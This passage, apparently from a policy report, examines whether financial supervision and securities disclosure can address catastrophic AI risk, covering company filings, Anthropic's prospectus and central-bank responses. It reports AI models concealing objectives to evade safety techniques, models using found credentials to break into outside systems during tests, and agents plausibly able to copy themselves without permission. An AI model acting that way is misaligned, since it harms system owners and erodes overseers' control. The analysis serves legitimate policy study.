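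Some AI risks fit even the narrow mandate. A cyberattack on payment systems could bankrupt sound banks within days, and Waller's objection to climate rules has little force here. The American agencies have already told banks, in their notice, to prepare for emerging risks, so a supervisor could ask a bank about AI-powered attacks without new doctrine. But this would put no pressure on the AI developer, and neither do the ECB's existing cyberattack tests.

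For the rest of catastrophic AI risk, supporters of a narrow mandate have a stronger case than they had on climate, because most of the harm would fall outside the financial system and frontier developers rely little on banks. The EU treaties have no clause on AI safety like the one on the environment. They do require a high level of protection for human health in all EU policies, but that would be a weak legal basis for a surcharge on AI loans.

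The speed of AI development is a good reason to act, and supporters of a broad mandate can argue that it leaves no time to wait for legislators, but it does not give supervisors legal authority. If a supervisor stretched the mandate, a successor could reverse the policy as quickly as the American agencies dropped their principles. A law that explicitly required supervisors to consider AI safety would settle the question of authority, though legislators willing to pass it could also regulate the developers directly.

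### Did financial rules take the place of a carbon price?

Most economists regard a carbon price, through a tax or a market in emission permits, as a more direct remedy for climate change than disclosure rules or green funds. Critics of climate finance worry that these measures let governments appear to act while avoiding a carbon price.

The broad record does not suggest that this happened everywhere. According to the World Bank, carbon prices covered about 12% of global emissions in 2015 and about 28% in 2025, the same decade in which climate finance developed. Coverage might have grown faster without the financial rules, and many of the prices are low. Europe's carbon market started in 2005, before the financial rules, and the EU tightened it while adding them.

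The US Senate gave up on a national carbon market in 2010, more than a decade before the SEC adopted its climate rule, so the rule did not displace a carbon price that was about to pass. It was closer to a substitute that an agency could adopt without Congress, and it fell when control of the agency changed.

Experiments suggest that offering an easy remedy can reduce support for a costly one. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Fewer chose the tax when they could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve. The experiments concerned household electricity rather than bank supervision, but they suggest that financial rules most reduce support for direct regulation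 when advocates exaggerate what financial rules can do.

The European evidence gives little support to the more hopeful theory that financial rules create measurements and expertise that a later law can use. Regulation came first there, because verifiers were already checking emissions at industrial sites for the carbon market. Their figures made disclosure useful, and researchers then used them to judge disclosure rules. For AI, company reports might help legislators write a licensing law, but only if the reports contained test results that an inspector could check.

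Displacement would especially damage AI disclosure because it would remove investors' main reason to respond. Suppose a disclosure scheme convinces legislators that the problem is under control, and investors halve their estimate of the chance of a restrictive law. The 200 basis points in the earlier example would fall to 100, and the scheme would have made dangerous work cheaper to fund.

### When a scenario's numbers fail

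Stress tests need figures for events that have not happened, and climate supervisors recently lost the basis for some of theirs. In November 2024 the NGFS published the fifth phase of its long-term scenarios, which used a new damage function, an equation that converts changes in temperature and rainfall into lost income. The function came from a study in *Nature* by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The study had estimated that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049.

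*Nature* published two critiques of the study in August 2025. The first found that the study's projected loss of 62% of global output by 2100 was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates (Retraction Watch, 2025). Much of the difference came from faulty economic data for Uzbekistan, and without that country the result was close to the earlier estimates. In the second, Christof Schötz argued that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to share the same weather and economic shocks, so a hundred of them provide far less evidence than a hundred independent cases.

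The authors accepted most of this and retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In their revised analysis, the expected loss of income over 26 years fell only from 19% to 17%. The range around it widened from 11–29% to 6–31%, according to the retraction note as reproduced by Legal Insurrection (2025), a conservative blog. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still missed strong correlations between distant but economically connected regions.

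The damage to supervision was limited. The NGFS (2025) explained that its short-term scenarios did not use the study, and that nearly all of its figures for transition risk, such as carbon prices, were unaffected. According to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, the ECB and the Bank of England had used the second phase of scenarios in their tests, and the central banks of Japan and Hong Kong had used the fourth. The lending studies described earlier therefore do not depend on the retracted work.

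The NGFS had warned users in August, but after the retraction it left the faulty figures in place and asked them to keep the problem in mind. Roger Pielke, a political scientist who often criticises climate research, objected to this in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*. The NGFS promised a new method for the scenarios due at the end of 2026 and an independent scientific committee to advise on them.

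Other critics think the usual damage estimates are too low. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises a report's objection that standard damage functions rise smoothly with temperature and leave out tipping points. In *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, Mike Coffin of the think tank Carbon Tracker also questioned the transition figures. He found it "very surprising" that oil prices rose in every NGFS scenario, including those in which people burn much less oil.

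Critics could find the error in the climate study because they could rerun the analysis without one country's data. Most of the numbers in an AI catastrophe scenario would have to come from experts, so nobody could expose a mistake that way.

Such a mistake would matter less in a stress test than in a capital requirement, because a stress test needs no agreed probability. If a supervisor had tied a capital requirement to the fifth-phase damage estimates, banks would have faced a much higher charge in 2024 and had a strong case for cancelling it a year later. The ECB limits the problem by capping its climate factor, so even a badly wrong stressor can't reduce a bond's collateral value by more than 5%. The cap would also prevent the ECB from responding fully if the danger proved much greater than it had assumed.

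## Company filings: what firms disclose about AI risk

American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about the most significant risks to their business, and a growing number now include AI. Companies disclose these risks mainly in the "Risk Factors" section of the annual report, which thousands of them file every year in the same format. These filings provide a direct test of whether developers disclose the dangers in their work, which is the first link in the chain.

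### What ordinary filings contain

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The reports covered 2020 to 2024, and in that time the share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% to 43%. The researchers checked 385 of the matches by hand and found only two that were not about AI.

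In 2024 the average company wrote only 2.7 sentences about AI risk. About a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk but did not mention AI when describing their business, which suggests that many were adding a standard warning.

The researchers then read 444 statements from 50 companies. They chose the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI risk. Most statements concerned either legal trouble, such as the cost of complying with new rules, or the danger of falling behind competitors. Many companies also mentioned cyberattacks and fraud by criminals using AI. None disclosed a dangerous capability in an AI model, although the sample included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

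The large technology companies tended to attribute possible harm to other people's misuse of AI and seldom to their own decisions. Meta, for example, warned that it might not know how third parties use the technology. A few companies were more concrete. Cognizant, which provides computing services, said that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias was complex and could reduce its profit margins. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues considered much of the rest boilerplate but did not measure how much.

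*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, looked beyond annual reports. It reviewed over 200 documents, including sustainability reports and separate reports on AI, from 25 technology companies and 25 others. The review was for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and campaigners. The table gives the share of the 50 companies that covered each topic.

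| Topic | Any report | Financial report | Sustainability report | AI report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of breaking the law or facing liability | 84% | 82% | 8% | 0% |
| Risk of cyberattack, data loss or system failure | 80% | 78% | 10% | 10% |
| Effects on fairness and discrimination | 64% | 36% | 22% | 44% |
| Effects on workers | 32% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| Harm to the environment | 30% | 12% | 24% | 8% |
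| Effects on national or global security | 6% | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Companies described threats to themselves almost entirely in their financial reports, but were more likely to describe effects on other people outside those reports or not at all. This is as expected under financial materiality, which covers only what matters to an investor. Only three of the 50 companies, all three in technology, covered effects on national or global security, the topic in the table closest to catastrophic risk.

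These percentages probably overstate how much the companies disclosed, because the reviewers counted a topic as covered however thin the coverage was, and included borderline cases. They found no quantitative measures and no formal disclosure of the risks of particular AI models, so an investor could have learned almost nothing from these documents about whether one developer's newest model was more dangerous than another's.

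Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 bulletins about significant company events that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classed two-thirds of those with enough text as positive. Most announced deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet together filed only 56 of the bulletins. Companies may have had few accidents large enough to affect investors, so these findings don't prove that they hid any. But a developer could have had many smaller safety failures without reporting any of them in these bulletins.

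### Anthropic's prospectus

A company must file a prospectus with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the most detailed description of catastrophic risk that a frontier developer has given investors. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages of risk factors in the roughly 300-page document. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) puts their length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for those in Meta's prospectus.

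Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It said its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It warned that a model whose aims differed from those it intended could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. It also said some models have become better at getting around safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether its models are safe.

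According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

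None of the 50 companies in the sample had disclosed anything like this. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down the danger. He complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats controlling its models as an ordinary problem because it wants to sound like a normal company.

Statements that Anthropic's leaders have made elsewhere give this criticism some force. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. According to The State of AI, an online publication, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

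The prospectus warnings that Nolan and Mills quote give no probability of catastrophe. Materiality depends on probability as well as magnitude, so an estimate would have helped investors. Anthropic had an understandable reason to leave one out, because it would have had to defend in court a figure that its own staff disagree about. But without one, investors could learn more about the company's view of the odds from interviews and social media than from the warnings.

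An investor alarmed by Anthropic's prospectus could do little except refuse to buy. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects most of the board. This weakens the approach that Berk and van Binsbergen recommend, in which investors keep their shares and vote for better behaviour. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of others affected by its conduct. This gives them more legal freedom than most directors to accept the cost of a precaution.

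### The amendment on AI-accelerated research

The most informative disclosure came after the first version. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for stronger precautions. One is reached when AI speeds up AI research so much that one year brings as much progress as two did before. That pace could leave much less time to find and fix dangers in each new model.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares how Anthropic described this risk in three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

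Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors and the public apparently learned from a securities filing that the company had crossed one of its own safety thresholds. This is the best evidence so far that disclosure law can make firms reveal information relevant to catastrophic risk, but it is not conclusive. Anthropic had said the day before that it planned to publish more about the acceleration, and might have disclosed this anyway.

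According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic also said in the 2 November amendment that it had no plans to let its Claude models design and build their successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changes to its safety policy to preserve human control.

Outsiders could check only part of the claim about acceleration. Anthropic had reported in August that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

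The November decision is harder to check because it depends on forecasts. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw more in a broader assessment, but Anthropic redacted material from the published version, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

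The concern is reasonable because rivals could use detailed evidence of how Anthropic's models speed up research to accelerate their own research. This may be the evidence investors would most need, and also the most dangerous to publish.

### What the share sale can show

The sale took place nine days after the second amendment. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic's base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The shares closed their first day up 17%, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

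The warnings evidently did not stop Anthropic from raising a record sum. It is much harder to say whether they raised its cost of capital, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. At the first day's closing price, the same shares would have raised nearly $14 billion more. But companies and their banks usually price new shares somewhat below what they think buyers would pay, and the 17% first-day gain is close to the long-run US average.

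A modest charge for catastrophic risk would be invisible in these figures. If shareholders who wanted an 8% return on constant payouts added the 10 basis points from the starting example, the company's value would fall by about 1.2%. Anthropic's share price has moved far more than that for other reasons. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that it fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December it was about 45% above $83, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

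Anthropic had also been making the general warnings in public for years, so many investors had heard them. If investors had already taken those warnings into account, repeating them in the prospectus would not change the price. Extinction risk in particular gives no reason to expect a discount on Anthropic compared with other companies, since extinction would make every investment worthless.

The news about accelerated research was less familiar, but it could have raised or lowered the share price. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor who read the November amendment could have concluded that the danger was growing or that the plan was working. Investors could therefore have taken the acceleration very seriously and still bid the price up.

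Investors do respond to news they can connect to profit. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's value after it announced its third-quarter revenue. Now that the shares trade every day, researchers could test whether investors also respond to safety news. They could measure how Anthropic's price moves just after an unexpected disclosure, subtract the movement in other AI shares, and repeat this over many disclosures, which a single share offering does not allow.

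### Do the warnings bind anyone?

Critics say risk factors mainly protect the company that writes them. If a disaster happens and shareholders sue, the company can point out that it warned them. But the warning does not oblige the company to do anything about the danger. For example, Anthropic told investors that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and it could truthfully say this without slowing down.

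Mowshowitz concluded in October that Anthropic would not restrain frontier development on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The prospectus does not explain the delay, Amodei did not attribute it to investor pressure, and no warning in a risk section could have compelled it.

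No regulator vouches for the warnings either. The prospectus cover carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. SEC staff review a new prospectus and can ask for changes, but they do not test AI models.

The reply to the critics is that firms can face serious penalties for lying or leaving out something important. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that false or incomplete filings can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. The State of AI makes a similar point about Anthropic. The company had talked about extinction for years with few consequences, but its officers and directors would have to sign the prospectus.

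American law is particularly strict about prospectuses. People who bought the shares can recover losses caused by a material falsehood or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers cannot recover more than the offer price, which limits claims from Anthropic's base offering to about $81 billion. That is far more than any of the surcharges calculated so far, but the money would go to misled shareholders, not to people harmed by an AI system.

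The threat of lawsuits can also make a warning more precise. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had misled them by describing the misuse of its users' data as possible when it had already happened. On 2 November Anthropic changed a warning that it might miss an acceleration to say that it had already missed one, and its lawyers may have had such cases in mind.

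Securities class actions alleging false or misleading statements about AI rose from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, with 12 more in the first part of 2025, according to a count cited by Strauss and colleagues.

But fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, and a warning that everyone gives carries little information. In the language of probability,

odds after reading = odds before × P(statement if reckless) ÷ P(statement if careful).

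Suppose an investor thinks a developer is equally likely to be reckless or careful. If 95% of reckless developers and 90% of careful ones would publish a general warning about catastrophe, reading that warning raises the investor's estimate that the developer is reckless from 50% to only about 51%. If 40% of reckless developers and 10% of careful ones would have to report that a model had broken into real systems, reading that report raises the estimate from 50% to 80%.

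Specific incidents are therefore much more useful than general warnings, but a company can disclose only the incidents it finds. Anthropic found its models' intrusions during cybersecurity evaluations. A developer that ran fewer tests, or did not examine the records afterwards, might have had nothing to disclose. If investors charged more to any company that reported incidents, developers would have a reason not to look for them. To avoid this, a disclosure rule would also have to require companies to report how they test their models or to let someone else test them.

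### Two plans for better disclosure

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to copy its 2023 cybersecurity rules. Those rules require listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Strauss and colleagues think the rules have made reports faster and easier to compare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are more cautious. They cite research showing that companies wrote more about cyber risk after earlier SEC guidance, but say researchers still disagree about whether the quality of disclosure improved.

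The plan has five parts:

- **Guidance:** the SEC would explain, with examples, how its existing rules apply to AI.
- **Incident reports:** a company would file a bulletin when an AI failure had a material effect on its business.
- **Annual reports:** a new section would cover how the company uses, tests and oversees AI, and which outside suppliers it depends on.
- **Enforcement:** the SEC would keep prosecuting companies that mislead investors about AI.
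- **Private companies:** Congress and the SEC would make it harder for very large companies to avoid public reporting.

The last part matters because a developer that never lists its shares can avoid most of these duties. Until 2012, an American company generally had to start reporting publicly once it had 500 shareholders of record. A law passed that year raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors, and excluded many employees from the count. A fund that pools money from hundreds of people can also count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such funds and require a company to register once it had raised a certain amount privately, such as $1 billion. Anthropic's decision to list solves this problem for one developer, but others could stay private.

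The plan mostly leaves out catastrophic risk. Strauss and colleagues deliberately base their incident reports on effects on the business rather than on a model's capabilities, which they regard as too abstract. A model that misprices a bank's loans would qualify as an incident, but one that broke into another organisation's systems might not, unless the break-in meaningfully affected the developer's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Anthropic's announcement that it expected AI to double the pace of research would probably not qualify either, since nothing had yet gone wrong.

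The plan could still reveal some early signs of danger. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies monitor how often their models produce harmful output and how often users get past the safeguards. They also want the SEC's guidance to treat important changes to safety measures as possible material incidents. If a developer weakened a safeguard to release a model sooner, investors might hear about it within days, but only if the company decided that the change mattered to investors.

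Partnership on AI's draft recommendations, published in July 2026, cover a wider range of harm but have no legal force. Any company could use them, whether it develops AI or only buys it. They set out ten disclosures under the TCFD's four headings, with detailed questions under each. A company might report which directors oversee AI, what share of its revenue comes from high-risk uses, how its contracts divide liability between it and its customers, and what its audits and incident reports show.

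The draft does not mention catastrophic risk by name. It comes closest in its questions about irreversible effects, national security and unknown risks, and in its suggestion that companies rank harms by how many people they affect, how grave they are and whether they can be repaired. A company that applied this ranking honestly would put human extinction first. But the draft's examples of high-risk uses are settings such as policing, hiring and critical infrastructure, and do not include models that could help make biological weapons or escape their developers' control. Partnership on AI also accepts that many effects of AI are not suited to measurement in numbers, so AI disclosure still has no equivalent of the tonne.

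The draft could have more influence in Europe, where some companies must already report their effects on society. Neither the European Union's reporting standards nor the ISSB's include a separate standard for AI, so the gap that Witzel and Bhargava identified in 2023 remains. But a company covered by the EU law must report any effect it judges to be material, even if no standard deals with the topic. So a large developer covered by the law would have to report catastrophe if it judged that to be a material effect of its work. Partnership on AI's questions could help it decide what to write. The EU's approach addresses harm to the public more directly than Strauss and colleagues' plan, but both rely on the company's own judgement.

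The SEC is unlikely to adopt either plan under its present leadership. Under Gary Gensler, who chaired it until January 2025, the SEC repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing", or exaggerating what their AI can do, and its staff asked for more specific accounts of AI risk. His successor, Paul Atkins, believes companies should disclose what a reasonable investor would care about, and has resisted writing special requirements for each new technology. In December 2025 an advisory committee of investors recommended new guidance on AI disclosure, but Atkins said existing rules could already cover AI.

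That position leaves in place the general duty to disclose material risks, which was enough to produce Anthropic's prospectus. The SEC has also continued to bring cases over false claims about AI. But these cases mostly punish companies for making their technology sound better than it is, so they give developers much less reason to reveal that it is more dangerous than people think.

### Safety reports under AI laws

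Some newer laws require safety reports whether or not the information matters to investors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies most of its duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of that risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

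The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers send regulators a safety report on each such model, though the public may see only a summary.

These laws come closer than the SEC's rules to what the first link of the chain requires, because they apply to private companies and concern harm to the public. An investor could compare developers' reports and ask a developer why it skipped a test that a rival ran. But under California's law, some of the most useful information goes to state officials rather than the public, including reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Developers can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

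Investors may not be the most attentive readers of the remaining disclosures. Partnership on AI analyzed who uses each kind of report, and it classes the technical documents developers publish about their models as primary reading for regulators, insurers and safety researchers, but only as "relevant" to investors. It considers incident reports of limited use to investors, although a company would use those reports to record that a model had escaped its controls.

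## Official reports: what financial authorities do about frontier AI

Regulators are a more likely audience than investors for technical evidence about AI models, and in 2026 financial authorities began to respond to it. The main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April but withheld from general release because it was so good at finding ways into computer systems. According to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, asked Anthropic to brief the Board's members on the model, and Anthropic agreed.

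On 28 August, Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* quotes him as calling cyber risk "the most immediate concern" for the financial system. Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that it should be a priority to "support safe and responsible model release and deployment" around the world, a task that lies largely outside finance.

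Unlike most official advice on AI, which covers how banks can protect themselves, this request concerns what developers do. But the letter is not binding, and Bailey presented the request as his own view. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said only that it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise".

### Cyberattacks

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its July 2026 report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, explains how AI models that are better at hacking remove the time that defenders rely on. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and often allows 90 days for a repair. Even after the flaw becomes public, attackers have needed time to turn it into a working attack. Frontier models can cut that time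 from weeks to hours. They can also study a newly released repair to work out what it fixes, then attack any bank that has not installed it.

Repairing software faster is also risky. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) notes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. A bank that has to install repairs at that pace has less time to test them, and a faulty repair can stop payments just as a hacker can.

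The Bank of England described three ways this could develop. In the best case, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. In the middle case, large banks cope but a supplier many of them share does not. In the worst case, criminals quickly get powerful models, unrepaired flaws pile up, and attacks hit several banks at once.

The ECB warned in May that frontier models were making severe and widespread disruption more likely, and its president, Christine Lagarde, has pointed to the tests of 109 banks described earlier. *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns* (Roux, 2026) reports that the European Systemic Risk Board wants financial supervisors to address these risks. In practice, this mostly means faster repairs, closer checks on suppliers and better recovery plans. The Board points to the EU's AI Act, which is not a financial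 law, for duties on AI developers.

### Reliance on a few suppliers

If many banks use the same model or cloud service, one failure can disrupt them all at the same time. The IMF recommends that authorities map these dependencies, set minimum standards for the main providers and plan for several services failing at once. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes work with the industry on dependence on outside model providers.

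The IMF also advises against policies that favor a small group of approved AI providers. That advice could conflict with safety policy. A law that allowed only three careful developers to sell frontier models might make catastrophe less likely but leave banks more exposed to a failure at any one of them.

European authorities also worry about losing access to AI models, because all but one of the leading providers that EU financial firms use have their headquarters outside the EU. The European Systemic Risk Board reported in July that Anthropic had suspended access to its latest models, citing American export controls. Banks and other organisations had been using restricted models to find flaws in their own software. So a government order has already interrupted access to a leading model, although on a small scale and without any accident. The Board urges the EU to build up its own expertise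 and capacity.

### Similar trading and borrowed money

A crash caused by many AI systems reacting in parallel is still mostly a future concern. The Bank of England found in July that trading firms used the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance rather than for trading without a human. The Bank is working on Project Logos, an experiment in which language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, so that central banks can see how the models behave together. Its Financial Policy Committee examined the subject again in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

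The authorities have quickly grown more concerned about debt. By June 2026, AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500's value, up from about a quarter in 2022. They also accounted for 41% of new American junk bonds in the first part of the year, excluding refinancing. Hedge funds have been borrowing more to buy shares, so a fall in AI shares could force them to sell other assets to repay their lenders.

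The Bank of England estimated the effects of a crash in which investors lose faith in AI profits and the American share market falls by 45% over six quarters. In this scenario, the extra interest that companies pay on their debt rises by 350 basis points, and British output falls by 2.2%. About half of the fall in output comes from more expensive credit and about a third from lower share prices. The Bank judged that its 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which British banks withstood, had covered shocks at least as severe. It was less confident about what would happen if the government bond market seized up at the same time.

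The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* took a more worried tone, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because a technology company may invest in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the investor's chips or computing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank put these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting debt, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments.

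Concern about AI defaults can work against safety, as credit ratings can, because an authority that fears a wave of defaults has some reason to hope that new models are released on schedule.

### Loss of control and mass casualties

The November report contains the clearest official statement about loss of control. It says recent incidents have shown "the challenges in aligning and controlling" individual AI agents and groups of them. Its summary describes the result as a greater cyber and operational threat to financial stability.

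The July report cited METR's finding that the AI agents developers use internally plausibly had the means to start running copies of themselves without permission, though not robustly. The Bank of England used this finding to judge how well models could sustain a covert cyberattack, whereas a safety researcher would read it as evidence about whether people can keep control of AI.

No comparable passage deals with AI that helps someone kill large numbers of people. The July report's section on consequences beyond cyber risk covers payments, trading and quantum computing. The IMF's post covers only markets, suppliers, supervision and cyber defense. The European Systemic Risk Board defines its subject as models that can materially affect cyber operations, which excludes a model whose danger lies in biology. The official summary of Bailey's letter mentions "threat capabilities" in general but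 explains only the cyber ones. Bailey called cyber risk the "most immediate" concern, which allows for other concerns, but he did not name any.

Because of these omissions, a developer could satisfy every recommendation in the documents and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons. The omissions follow from the authorities' mandates and do not show that central bankers think a pandemic is unlikely.

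### Legal powers that could reach a developer

A financial authority could use five existing powers to put pressure on an AI developer that sells to banks or borrows from them.

| Power | Who is covered | What authorities can demand | AI developers designated |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury names as critical to finance | Information, resilience tests, incident reports and changes to the service | Units of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for their cloud services |
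| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Technology suppliers that EU authorities name as critical | Information, inspections and answers to recommendations | The same three groups on the first list, but no specialist AI developer |
| US examination of banks' suppliers | Companies that perform certain services for banks | Access for examiners, as if the bank did the work itself | The law has no public designation |
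| Limits on large exposures | Banks | A cap on what a bank can lend to one borrower or connected group | Not needed, as every borrower counts |
| Capital add-ons | Individual banks | More of the owners' money to cover a neglected risk | Not needed |

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier for oversight by financial regulators only if the supplier's failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the country's financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators can then order the supplier to make changes and, in serious cases, restrict its business with financial firms. Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained in April that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

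The Treasury designated its first critical third parties in July. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* lists units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among these first four. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added five more in November, for a total of nine.

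The regime may still apply to their models indirectly. Banks can buy Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's through Microsoft's, so a regulator could ask whether those services would keep working through an attack or the sudden loss of a model. It would have no obvious basis for asking whether the model could help someone outside finance build a weapon.

**The EU act.** European authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. It named 19 companies, including the European cloud units of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $67 billion a year. For a developer with that annual turnover, the maximum penalty would be $1.8 million a day,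 or about $330 million over six months.

The penalty is for obstructing the authorities, not for supplying a dangerous service. If a supplier cooperates but ignores the authorities' recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. A developer that made a tenth of its sales to European financial firms would lose at most that tenth of its sales. The act also requires banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the European Systemic Risk Board warns that the register may miss dependencies further down the supply chain.

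**American examinations.** The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal bank regulators examine outside companies that do a bank's bookkeeping, data processing and similar work. Examiners visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia under such powers in 2019. They could probably examine a developer whose model checked a bank's payments for fraud. The law applies less clearly if a bank's staff only use a chatbot, and it gives examiners little reason to inspect a model the developer has not released to anyone.

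**Limits on large exposures.** Under international rules, a bank can risk no more than 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, on one borrower or group of connected borrowers. A bank with $60 billion of this capital could lend an AI developer up to $15 billion, whether the developer is careful or reckless.

The limit could bind sooner if supervisors decided that several borrowers would fail together. The rules treat borrowers as connected if, for example, one gets at least half of its yearly income from the other. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracts, so the two could eventually count as a single risk. Treating them that way would protect banks against a chain of defaults, and might make it harder for Oracle to borrow for OpenAI's data centers.

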